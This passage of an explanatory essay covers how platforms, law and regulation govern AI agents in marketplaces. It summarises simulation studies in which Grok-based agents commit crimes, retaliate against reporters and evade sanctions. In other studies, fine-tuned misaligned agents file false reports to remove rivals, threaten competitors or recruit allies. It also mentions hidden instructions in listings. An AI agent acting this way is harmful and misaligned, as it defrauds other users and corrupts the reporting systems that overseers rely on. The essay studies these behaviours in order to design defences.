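If the phone arrives with a dead battery, the marketplace's record will still show a completed sale, so the marketplace will not know about the problem unless the buyer or her agent reports it. Reports matter even more for agents that operators run on their own computers. No intermediary can monitor those agents, so the people and agents they deal with may be the only ones who see the harm.

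Reporting was one of the least developed steps when Chan and colleagues surveyed it. Some AI companies paid outsiders for finding bugs, OpenAI let users flag faulty or illegal custom chatbots, and a few civil society groups collected reports of broader incidents. These systems took reports from people rather than agents, and no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond to the broader incidents. A marketplace can fill part of this gap with a complaints desk, where it checks each complaint against its records and decides whether the seller broke a rule.

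If a sale turns out to be fraudulent, the platform may be able to undo it. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, and Chan and colleagues propose extending such rollbacks to agents' actions. A refund is simple while the money is still in escrow, but nobody can recall a home address that the seller's agent has already passed on.

The marketplace can also fine a seller, lower its rating, suspend it or remove it. To remove an agent, the marketplace revokes its credentials and closes the account behind it. Unlike a fine, removal doesn't rely on the agent or its operator caring about punishment. A removed agent cannot sell on that site again, whatever it was trained or told to do. But its operator can return under another name if accounts are easy to open, so removal is only effective if the marketplace checks identities well when accounts are opened.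 Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating multiple fake accounts to stream it.

### Refusal and punishment in a simulated town

A platform can refuse harmful actions or punish them afterwards. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated town of ten AI agents. They rebuilt Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a society of ten agents running on xAI's Grok model turned violent and lost all its members within four days. They again used only Grok because it was the hardest case.

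Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and chose from 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and burning down a building. In the baseline town, nobody enforced any rules. Under strict refusal, the system blocked every call to the four crime tools. Under punishment, crimes went ahead, but a victim or witness could report them, and the system sanctioned the offender if it judged the report to be proven.

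Study 1 ran for three simulated days and included towns in which the agents signed every action but nobody used the signatures, which made no meaningful difference. The signed towns averaged 8.7 crimes per run and the baseline towns 12.3, but there were only three runs of each, and the baseline counts ranged from zero to 33. Strict refusal blocked 87 attempted crimes and let none through. One of the three strict-refusal towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy, which had nothing to do with crime.

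The study also tried a looser rule that allowed a fixed number of each crime. In one run, the agents reached the limit for intimidation and moved on to punching. If a platform blocks only the most common offence, agents may commit more of another.

Study 2 made crime more rewarding and directly compared refusal with punishment. Agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few victims went there. Study 3 let them report from anywhere and ran for two simulated days instead of three. One character, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table counts the other nine agents separately. Each row gives the total for five runs.

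| Study and rule | All crimes | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Reports proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, punishment without signed records | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, punishment with signed records | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 2, strict refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, punishment without signed records | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, punishment with signed records | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

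No crimes occurred in any of the eight strict-refusal runs across the first two studies, as expected, because the system disables the crime tools. This shows that the mechanism worked rather than that the agents behaved better, since they kept trying and the system refused 124 attempts.

In Study 2, the towns with either kind of punishment had more crime overall than the town with no enforcement. But among the nine agents other than Anchor, crime fell from 39 to 18 with punishment, and to 9 when punishment was combined with signed records. In Study 3, towns with signed records had less crime in four of the five pairs of runs. Study 3 had no unpoliced town for comparison, but its towns had 15.4 crimes per simulated day without signed records and 11.8 with them, compared with 12.7 in Study 2's unpoliced town. Even with good proof, then, punishment may have done little to reduce total crime.

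Signed records proved 92% of reports in Study 3, and the three unproven reports matched no actual crime. Without signed records, victims and witnesses proved 42%. Most of this gap follows from an assumption. When there were no signed records, the system accepted each genuine report with a probability taken from police statistics in New South Wales, such as 48.6% for intimidation and 30% for punching, and nobody weighed the witnesses' accounts. A marketplace that already keeps good logs would prove more reports without signatures, so it would gain less from adding them.

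Sanctions had little effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in Study 3 and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them, committing 32 such crimes in Study 3. A platform that relies on complaints therefore has to protect the agents that make them. Refusal avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a complaint.

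### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues worked out whether punishment in Study 3 was severe enough to deter an agent that weighed costs and benefits. They did this for intimidation, the most common crime. The expected cost of a crime is the chance that someone reports it, times the chance that the report is proved, times the penalty. A crime earned 80 points of Influence, a score that also set an agent's pay for work. A proved report cost 210, and agents reported about a third of crimes:

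- with signed records, 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69
- without them, 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

Both are below 80, so crime was profitable even when proof was certain. By the same formula, for crime to just break even, agents would have had to report 38% of crimes with signed records, only slightly more than they did, or 78% without them. The platform could instead raise the penalty to about 242 with signed records or about 500 without. Better proof therefore makes moderate penalties workable, but it doesn't help when nobody reports the crime. In the phone market, many buyers might never complain because they don't notice the fault or don't think $240 is worth the trouble.

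This calculation does not explain Anchor's behavior. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in Study 2, crime fell in only three of six pairs of runs, so the points do not seem to have been the main motive. The calculation fits a seller's operator better, since he wants money and can lose it. To deter him, the penalty has to exceed what he earns from the sales that go unpunished, and suspending one of his agents may cost him very little if he can start another.

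Deterrence worked somewhat better in other simulations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one in which agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, and another in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model to keep cooperating. They also cite a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than sanctions or a court with access to a public ledger. Together, the experiments favour refusal where a platform can use it, but they do not show that punishment is useless.

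### How far the results reach

The town experiments are a narrow test. All the agents used one Grok model, and one character drove most of the crime, so the results mainly show how punishment works on an agent whose instructions reward conflict. Each condition had only three or five runs, and the researchers did no significance tests. They also told the agents how enforcement worked. Agents in the signed towns read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read only that it might be, so the fall in crime could have come from the proof, the announcement or both.

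The researchers were testing their own system, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run, which limits selective reporting. They concede that simpler tools could have worked as well in these three studies. A central log would have supplied equally certain proof, and an ordinary filter could have blocked the crime tools. The results therefore support platform enforcement in general, provided that whoever runs the platform is honest. The researchers drop that assumption in a fourth study.

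The town's crimes were also unusually easy to recognise because each was a separate tool. The researchers could remove all four without considering whether agents had other uses for them. They did not measure how much strict rules hindered honest agents. In a marketplace, a dishonest seller posts listings, accepts offers and sends messages just as an honest one does, so the company cannot ban those actions and has to find some fact that distinguishes the fraudulent ones.

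A marketplace can check its own records to see whether a phone has already been sold or whether the courier has delivered it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues restrict their rules to questions like these, which a machine can always decide. Their system could block a punch, but agents in the town could still use permitted messages to insult or mislead one another, or to plot against a third. They leave those harms to the training and monitoring of the model. Similarly, the phone marketplace can make a double sale impossible, but it may have to wait for the buyer to complain if the seller's agent describes a scratched phone as "like new".

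## When the platform errs, cheats or is exploited

The rules in the simulated town worked because the engine applied them faithfully. A real marketplace has an owner, who may also have agents trading on it. If the company that hosts the phone market also sells phones there, it has a reason to let its own agents cheat, and it controls the log that would expose them. Even an honest company may believe a false complaint, or convince itself that an agent that costs it advertising revenue is a security risk.

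### A host that cheats

In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's ten agents among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three each, and C had four, including Anchor, who had committed most of the crime in the earlier studies. The system blocked the use of crime tools, and agents could report any crime that got through.

In half of the runs, C hosted the platform. It ran the check that blocked crimes, kept the only log and used that log to judge every complaint. C did this properly when it was honest, but when it cheated, it skipped the check for its own agents and deleted their crimes from the log. Every four simulated hours, a cheating C also had one of its agents falsely accuse a random agent from A or B of intimidation.

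The other runs had no host. Each organisation ran its own checking software, and every action was a signed entry in a record that all three held. An action took effect only if the other two organisations' software accepted it. A complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own confirmed the crime. C was honest in some of these runs and tried the same cheats in others. Each arrangement had five runs of two simulated days.

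| Arrangement | Crimes | Crime attempts refused | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None made |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Under the cheating host, agents also filed 42 complaints about C's agents, and C upheld none of them. Each of the 55 false accusations led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

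Most of this follows from the design. The researchers scripted the cheating, so the model did not decide to cheat. A host that deletes its agents' crimes from the only log will always clear them, and C cannot distort judgments about its own agents when the rule excludes C's account of them. The researchers counted a run as valid only if it produced these outcomes. The study therefore demonstrates that the shared record works as designed, but it does not estimate how often real platforms cheat.

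The script did not set the number of crimes or their victims. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, with between 4 and 32 per run. Of these, 39 were against agents of its own organisation, C, and C's agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints. By protecting Anchor, the host failed agents on its own side as well as its rivals.

The study tested the shared record under easier conditions than a real market might present. C cheated to help its own agents but enforced the rules honestly on everyone else's. C could also have refused every legitimate action by A and B, because the study's rule gave each organisation a veto over the others. If B had joined C in lying, the two could have upheld a false accusation against A.

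A dispute between one buyer and one seller would be even harder to settle, because excluding the accused's software would leave only the accuser's. A real system would need a neutral third party, or would have to require the accuser to produce an entry signed by the accused, since the accuser could not forge that signature.

### Agents that kept complaining

A's and B's agents reported more crimes once their reports went nowhere, whereas the researchers had expected them to stop reporting. They suffered 11 crimes and filed three complaints on the first day, then suffered 21 and filed 24 on the second. They attempted five crimes against C's agents under the cheating host, compared with six under the honest one, although the researchers had expected them to strike back. No agent proposed removing one of C's agents from the town, which the rules allowed.

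Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that operators cannot currently rely on agents to notice or correct a dishonest host. The result is consistent with that, but the agents' prompts could also explain it. Every prompt stated that the system refused crime tools and that the record would prove any reported crime. Both statements were false under the cheating host, so an agent that trusted its prompt had good reason to keep complaining. Two days may also have been too short for agents to give up on the system.

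Either way, an operator shouldn't assume a complaints desk works just because an agent keeps using it. To find out, the buyer in the phone market would have to check what happened to her agent's complaints.

### False accusations against rivals

Agents can use a platform against their rivals, even if it judges complaints honestly, when it accepts those complaints too easily. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings. In one, marketing agents wrote posts and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. In another, pairs of chatbot services answered the same request and competed for votes. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse if they caught too much. Agents in each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report rivals that broke them.

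Half of the agents were bad. The researchers made some by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They made others by prompting the model to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or direct instructions to abuse the reporting system. In the first version of that system, any report removed the reported agent for the rest of the 15-round run.

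The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than good agents. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many more false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reporting, but some reasoned explicitly about using reports to get rid of competitors, which no good agent did. A few threatened their rivals or tried to recruit other agents to file reports.

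In the fishing setting, by contrast, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing hurts everyone on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders. In the other two settings, removing any competitor, even one that broke no rule, frees up votes. The phone market is more like these two, because a seller gains customers when an honest rival disappears.

Prompted agents were less selective. Even those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that the system removed most of the agents within three rounds.

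More fine-tuning on the misaligned data led to more false reports, and a second model behaved similarly. But adding competitors did not clearly change the rate of abuse, so operators of a small marketplace shouldn't assume that its size protects it.

### A reliability score for accusers

The obvious fix is to check a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model do this, because a large one would be too expensive to run on every report. Checking helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But an agent whose report failed the check could file another one in the next round, and the platform had to check each new report.

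Removing the author of any rejected report would stop that, but it would also remove honest agents that made a mistake. The researchers' preferred solution keeps a reliability score for each agent. If the platform has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the basic score is:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When it reports a rival, its reliability is added to the rival's suspicion score, and the platform runs a check once that score reaches 2/3, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger one. If that report is rejected, the newcomer's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next report triggers a check only if another agent has reported the same rival.

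An agent can get around the basic score by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, its reliability is still 12/23, or about 0.52. The improved version counts each false report more heavily than the last:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + ... + f))

Here k sets how much a false report counts compared with a true one. If k is 3, a newcomer's reliability score drops to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. An agent with ten true and ten false reports scores about 0.07 under this escalating penalty, compared with 0.28 under a flat penalty of three per false report. If the agent continued with the same mix of reports, its score would keep falling under the escalating penalty but settle at 0.25 under the flat one.

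Low reliability only makes an agent's accusations count for less. It does not get the agent removed, so an honest agent that makes an occasional mistake can stay in the market.

The table shows how well each rule separated bad agents from good ones when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
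|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the author of a rejected report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

At its best, the new approach removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule while catching the same share of bad ones. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and it used less computation than checking every report in eight of them.

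The escalating score was not always the best choice. When prompts explicitly told chatbot agents to abuse the reporting system, removing false accusers scored 6.83 and the escalating score only 1.83. But this harsher rule did worse than chance against the fine-tuned agents in the same setting. A platform that doesn't know what kind of attacker it faces has good reason to prefer the escalating score, because it never fails badly.

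In these simulations, every agent was either good or bad, and no attacker tried to trick the checking model. Like removal, the score works only if the marketplace checks identities, since a seller whose reliability had fallen to 1/6 could return to 2/3 by opening a new account. The score also doesn't protect against a dishonest host, because the host decides which reports to uphold. It could reject true complaints about its own agents and then treat the victims as unreliable.

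### Amazon, Perplexity and rival shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises a different problem, because a platform that excludes an agent for security reasons may also be excluding a competitor. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send websites a label that an AI agent was active, and Amazon could have used that label to block it.

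Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that its agents could not use the store, and it sued in November 2025. It argues that companies that buy things for customers should do so openly and accept a refusal. Its spokesperson has compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also told the appeals court that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). This argument has some merit, because a store can see patterns across many customers' accounts that no single customer could.

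Perplexity argues that the user has given permission and that the assistant is only software carrying out her wishes, much like a browser that fills in her address at checkout. It also calls the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

Amazon does have money at stake. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest phone ignores adverts, and the news site SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the company might lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue. Amazon also offers its own AI shopping assistant, which it added to its search bar in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Its security concerns may still be sincere, since a company can worry about both its customers' passwords and its profits.

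The appeals court suspended Amazon's March 2026 order against Perplexity while it considered the case, then lifted the order on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) held for the court that, under federal and Californian hacking law, the user rather than Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool. The judge was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using the assistant.

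The court called Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Perplexity said it had since dealt with the risks, and that the expert could not fully reproduce them. The court concluded that an order against Perplexity would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

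This narrow ruling on a preliminary order did not decide whether Amazon's security argument was a pretext, or whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its assistant's actions. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling stands after Amazon's failed challenge in September, and the case continues in the district court.

Amazon has since turned to its terms of service. On the evening of September 20, it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

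Amazon's complaints about Muse mix security with commerce. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, and either would be a legitimate security concern for a marketplace. Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment details. Constantin reports that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing its personalised shopping pages, which is mostly a commercial concern.

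An independent expert could check the claim about passwords. If Meta turned out to be right and Muse began to identify itself, a platform that still blocked Muse would need a reason other than security. It would also help to know whether Amazon's own assistant has to meet the same requirements. A shop may be entitled to turn away an agent for commercial reasons, but it should not present those as security reasons.

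The dispute also complicates the case for agent identification. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, which the lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned wrote before the August ruling, advises developers to have their agents identify themselves, keep audit logs and record users' consent, so that platforms will be more willing to accept them. But identification makes an agent easy to block as well as accountable, and developers will be reluctant to identify their agents if doing so gets them excluded. A platform that wants agents to identify themselves may therefore have to publish its conditions for admission and keep to them.

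### Checks on the platform's power

The shared record is the most thorough protection against a host that alters its log, but it creates privacy problems. Every party holds a copy of every entry, so if the buyer's agent puts her address in one, every seller in the group receives it. The relay that carries the entries receives only encrypted contents, but it can still detect who deals with whom and when. If the others exclude a party, they can't make it give back the data it already has.

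Hyland-Wood and colleagues also did not let their agents attack the protocol, and have not yet published the results of a security audit. And no record can force a platform to admit a rival's agent.

A marketplace might get some of the benefit more simply by giving both sides a signed receipt for every sale. If the marketplace later deleted the sale from its log, the buyer would still have proof. Receipts would not reveal sales between other parties, so they protect against fewer kinds of cheating but expose much less information.

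For honest mistakes, an appeal is the more natural remedy. Ye and Steinhardt removed agents permanently based on a very small model's output. A marketplace could instead suspend the seller and have a person or a stronger model review the case. It could also let the seller keep trading but hold payments in escrow until the review ends, which limits both an honest seller's losses and the damage a dishonest one can do. But appeals take staff time, and bad agents could flood the system with them, as they do with reports.

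An appeal is useless if the cheating platform decides it. Courts are independent, but nine months passed between Amazon's lawsuit and the appeals court's decision, which concerned only a preliminary order. That is too long for a dispute over a $240 phone. An independent arbitrator whom both sides accept would be faster, but would help only if the platform had to obey the ruling.

Auditors can look for patterns that a single victim would miss. In the fourth study, an auditor would have found that C rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents and upheld all 55 of its agents' accusations against others. That contrast alone would justify an investigation. But C had also deleted the crimes from the log, so each rejection would have looked correct when checked against it. The auditor would also need to collect evidence directly from the complainants.

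*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already run commercially, but they, too, are dependable only when the company deploying the model cooperates. A regulator with the power to demand records could make audits harder to evade.

Operators can also leave for a rival platform, which gives a marketplace a reason to judge complaints fairly, as long as operators notice when it doesn't. But operators who leave may lose business if most buyers stay behind, and an honest seller may have to rebuild his reputation from nothing. Competition can also lower standards if platforms attract sellers by vetting them less, so it does more to discourage platforms from excluding too many agents than from admitting too many.

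### When one service fails for everyone

A central service can spread a mistake to everyone who relies on it. If one operator sets up a filter badly, that operator's agent is exposed. But if a shared registry clears a malicious skill, every agent that installs it may be exposed. If the registry wrongly flags a useful skill, nobody can download it.

Outages create a similar problem. Suppose the phone market relies on one service to verify identities, approve payments and hold money in escrow. If that service goes down, the marketplace can stop all sales or let them go ahead unchecked. Stopping is usually better where money is involved, even though honest traders would lose business, because an attacker who knew that sales would go ahead unchecked would have a reason to cause an outage. A discussion forum might reasonably let agents keep posting for an hour without some of the checks.

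It would be worse if an attacker took control of the service. The attacker would have all the powers of the cheating host, including expelling honest agents, even though the marketplace's owner had done nothing dishonest. Keeping identity checks, payments and complaints in separate systems would limit the damage but would create more connections to secure and maintain. Protections inside the buyer's agent, including its $250 spending limit, would still work.

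Removing the central host does not necessarily prevent outages. In the fourth study, an action took effect only after every other organisation had accepted it, so if one organisation's software had gone offline, neither of the other two could have acted. Requiring fewer approvals would keep the market running but would make it easier for dishonest organisations to approve one another's crimes.

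## Liability, regulation and official identity schemes

A marketplace can expel a seller's agent and keep the seller's deposit, but it cannot seize the money in his bank account, force his internet provider to identify him or send him to prison. The state can do all three, and the seller is more likely than his agent to respond to a threat of punishment.

Legal penalties can also be much larger than a platform's. Suppose the seller can replace an expelled account for $20, and one fraud in ten leads to expulsion. Expulsion then costs him an average of $2 per fraud. A court can make him repay what he took and add a fine or a prison term, which may deter him even if few of his frauds are discovered.

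An operator probably can't avoid liability by blaming its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. States can also sue developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety.

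Criminal fraud generally requires intent. An operator who orders fake listings has that intent, but one whose agent has learned to call scratched phones "like new" usually does not, and a buyer misled by that agent has to rely on civil law. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) argues that the law of agency, product liability and contract gives only partial guidance when an agent causes harm on its own initiative.

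### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The state can make people pay for harm after they cause it, or require them to take precautions beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

Liability gives people a reason to be careful because they expect to pay for the harm they do. If someone spends x on care, and an accident that does harm L then has probability p(x), society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. But an injurer who owns only y, and would face a successful suit with probability q, will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(L, y). Injurers therefore take too little care if they cannot pay for all the harm or might never face a suit.

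For example, suppose a $10,000 safeguard cuts the yearly chance that an agent causes a $1 million loss from 3% to 1%. It prevents an average of $20,000 in losses a year, so it is worth buying. An operator with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves him only $4,000 a year, or $2,000 if half of such losses lead to a successful suit. He won't buy it unless a regulator makes him, and the regulator has to know that it is worth the price.

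Shavell's four tests for choosing between liability and regulation are who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run. He thought knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of avoiding a lawsuit favour regulation, but AI agents complicate this analysis.

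An operator knows what it told its agent to do and which accounts the agent can use, and no regulator could learn this about millions of operators. But a consumer knows little about how the model inside her agent behaves. AISI found in tests that some models would take hostile actions against outsiders, which an ordinary shopper could not have discovered. A platform knows more than anyone else about patterns of fraud among its sellers. Liability therefore suits decisions about spending limits or marketplace rules, while regulators have a better case for requiring tests of the models.

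**Ability to pay.** Most sellers could refund one $240 phone, but an agent can cheat 5,000 buyers, and few individuals could repay $1.2 million. A large marketplace could repay that much, and if a new one could not, the state could require it to carry insurance.

A buyer who wouldn't bother to complain to the marketplace is even less likely to sue, and one who wants to sue may be unable to find the seller. Blycha and colleagues point out that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A platform is easier to find, but a buyer who sues it has to prove that its carelessness caused her loss, and much of the evidence will be in the platform's own logs.

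**Administrative cost.** Courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check careful operators as well as careless ones. Inspecting millions of people's shopping agents would be impractical, but inspecting a few dozen large developers and platforms would cost much less, perhaps even less than hearing thousands of lawsuits.

Small operators are the hardest case, because lawsuits don't deter them enough and there are too many of them to inspect. The state can reach them indirectly by regulating the products they use and the markets they trade in. For large platforms, liability should work reasonably well when victims notice the harm and can prove it, but rules are more useful for harms they miss or can't prove.

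In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that it is often best to use both liability and regulation. The regulator sets a minimum standard for those whom lawsuits would not deter, but sets it lower than it would without liability. Liability gives an operator whose agent is unusually dangerous a reason to do more than the minimum.

### The least-cost avoider

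Often several parties could have prevented the same loss. Under the least-cost-avoider rule, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law should put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then prevent the harm if prevention costs less than the expected loss.

Suppose one sale in 50 on the phone market goes wrong and costs the buyer $240, an average of $4.80 per sale. The cheapest remedy depends on the cause:

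- If a seller promises one phone to two buyers, the marketplace can prevent this for a few cents by reserving the phone. The buyer can't prevent it at all, so the marketplace should pay.
- If a seller lies about a scratched screen, he could have told the truth for nothing. Inspecting every phone might cost the marketplace $15 per sale, which is more than the average loss. The seller should pay.
- If a listing contains a hidden instruction, the marketplace can scan the listing once, whereas a thousand visiting agents would each have to filter it. The marketplace should pay for attacks that an ordinary scan would have caught.

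Placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost fails if that party can't pay or has disappeared. A dishonest seller could refrain from fraud at no cost, but making him liable won't help if nobody can find him. The marketplace may then be the best remaining party to hold liable, since it can require a deposit before he lists anything.

The rule also works poorly when both sides need to take care. If the marketplace refunds every loss, a buyer has less reason to give her agent a spending limit. Courts often handle this by reducing the damages they award to a careless victim.

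Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the person or company deploying an agent should be strictly liable, which means paying for harm even without having been careless. They warn that strict liability could discourage the use of agents if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Under Calabresi's rule, strict liability suits a firm that chooses its agent's goals and permissions, because the firm can often prevent harm cheaply. A consumer who buys a finished product usually has to rely on the developer to find flaws in the model.

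### Should the state pay bounty hunters?

Even a well-designed rule needs someone to enforce it. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler worried that public enforcers would take bribes. If an inspector on a fixed salary catches someone who owes a $10,000 fine, both gain from a $3,000 bribe. One remedy is to pay inspectors so well that they fear losing the job. Another is to let private firms compete to catch offenders and keep the fines, because a firm that can collect $10,000 has no reason to accept $3,000.

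William Landes and Richard Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that such rewards could produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm, and the state wants offenders to face an expected penalty equal to that harm. Catching an offender costs more than collecting a fine, so the state can save money by catching only 5% of offenders and fining each of them $20,000.

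If private hunters receive that $20,000, however, more will join in as long as another catch costs less than the reward. They might catch 40% of offenders. The expected penalty would then be $8,000, eight times the harm, and people might give up useful activities for fear of breaking the rule by accident. The state could cut the fine to $4,000, which might reduce the share caught to 25% and bring the expected penalty back to $1,000. But society would then pay to catch five times as large a share of offenders for the same deterrence.

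Landes and Posner also noted that public officials can ignore trivial breaches of an overly broad law, while a private enforcer will pursue any breach that pays. Private enforcers can also do too little. A. Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980 that they will ignore an offender who is too poor to pay a worthwhile fine, even if catching him would prevent a lot of harm. A fraudster who hides his money might escape for the same reason.

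Bounties on malicious agents would make overenforcement more likely because software would let one hunter run thousands of decoy buyers. A decoy could also provoke the offence. The agents in Wang and colleagues' bazaar promised the same item to several buyers more often under time pressure, so a decoy might induce a seller's agent to do this by giving it a false deadline. Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and a cash reward would give agents another reason to file them.

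Still, a bounty could help where victims don't report crimes. In the simulated town, agents reported slightly too few crimes to make crime unprofitable, even when proof was certain. A small reward might raise reporting enough to change that.

Landes and Posner's argument suggests separating the reward from the fine. The state could fine a fraudulent operator $20,000, pay the bounty hunter $500 and keep the rest, so that a heavy penalty would not attract too many hunters. It could pay only once per operator, so that hunters gain nothing from reporting the same fraud repeatedly. It should also refuse to pay for offences that the hunter provoked, and take a deposit that the hunter loses if the accusation is false.

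### Binding law and guidance in late 2026

Most official documents specifically about AI agents are advisory and address the firms that build or run the agents. Platforms' binding duties come mainly from laws written with human sellers in mind. The table covers the EU, China, Singapore and the US standards agency NIST.

| Measure | Legal force | Who it addresses | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
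| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Developers and professional users | Controls on high-risk uses; telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| EU Digital Services Act | Binding | Platforms | Checks on business sellers; complaints and appeals |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers and, in some cases, platforms | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software |
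| China's opinions on agents, May 2026 | Policy guidance | Regulators, developers and platforms | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors |
| China's agent standards, GB/Z 185-2026 | Guidance | Developers and platforms | Identity codes and common rules for communication |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations deploying agents | Limits on agents' access and human accountability |
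| NIST's identity work | Voluntary | Organisations running agents | Identification and access control |

The EU AI Act does little to help the cheated phone buyer. Its strictest rules for users and developers cover listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which do not include negotiating the price of a phone. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as "deployers". Developers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but this duty does not clearly require one agent to identify itself to another.

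The Digital Services Act matters more to the marketplace. Online marketplaces in the EU, except small firms, must collect business sellers' names, contact details and payment accounts, and make best efforts to check them. They must let users challenge decisions. They must also suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, and stop processing complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones. This is a cruder version of Ye and Steinhardt's reliability score. The seller checks apply only to traders, so they would miss a private person whose agent sells his old phone.

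The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation without proving carelessness, and courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a buyer whose only loss was $240 would have to seek compensation another way.

China is moving towards stricter rules. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the opinions that three government bodies issued on 8 May 2026. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses of agents to allow, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls. Lower-risk uses, including office work and entertainment, rely more on self-assessment and platforms' own governance. The opinions also call for research into registration platforms that would manage agents' identities.

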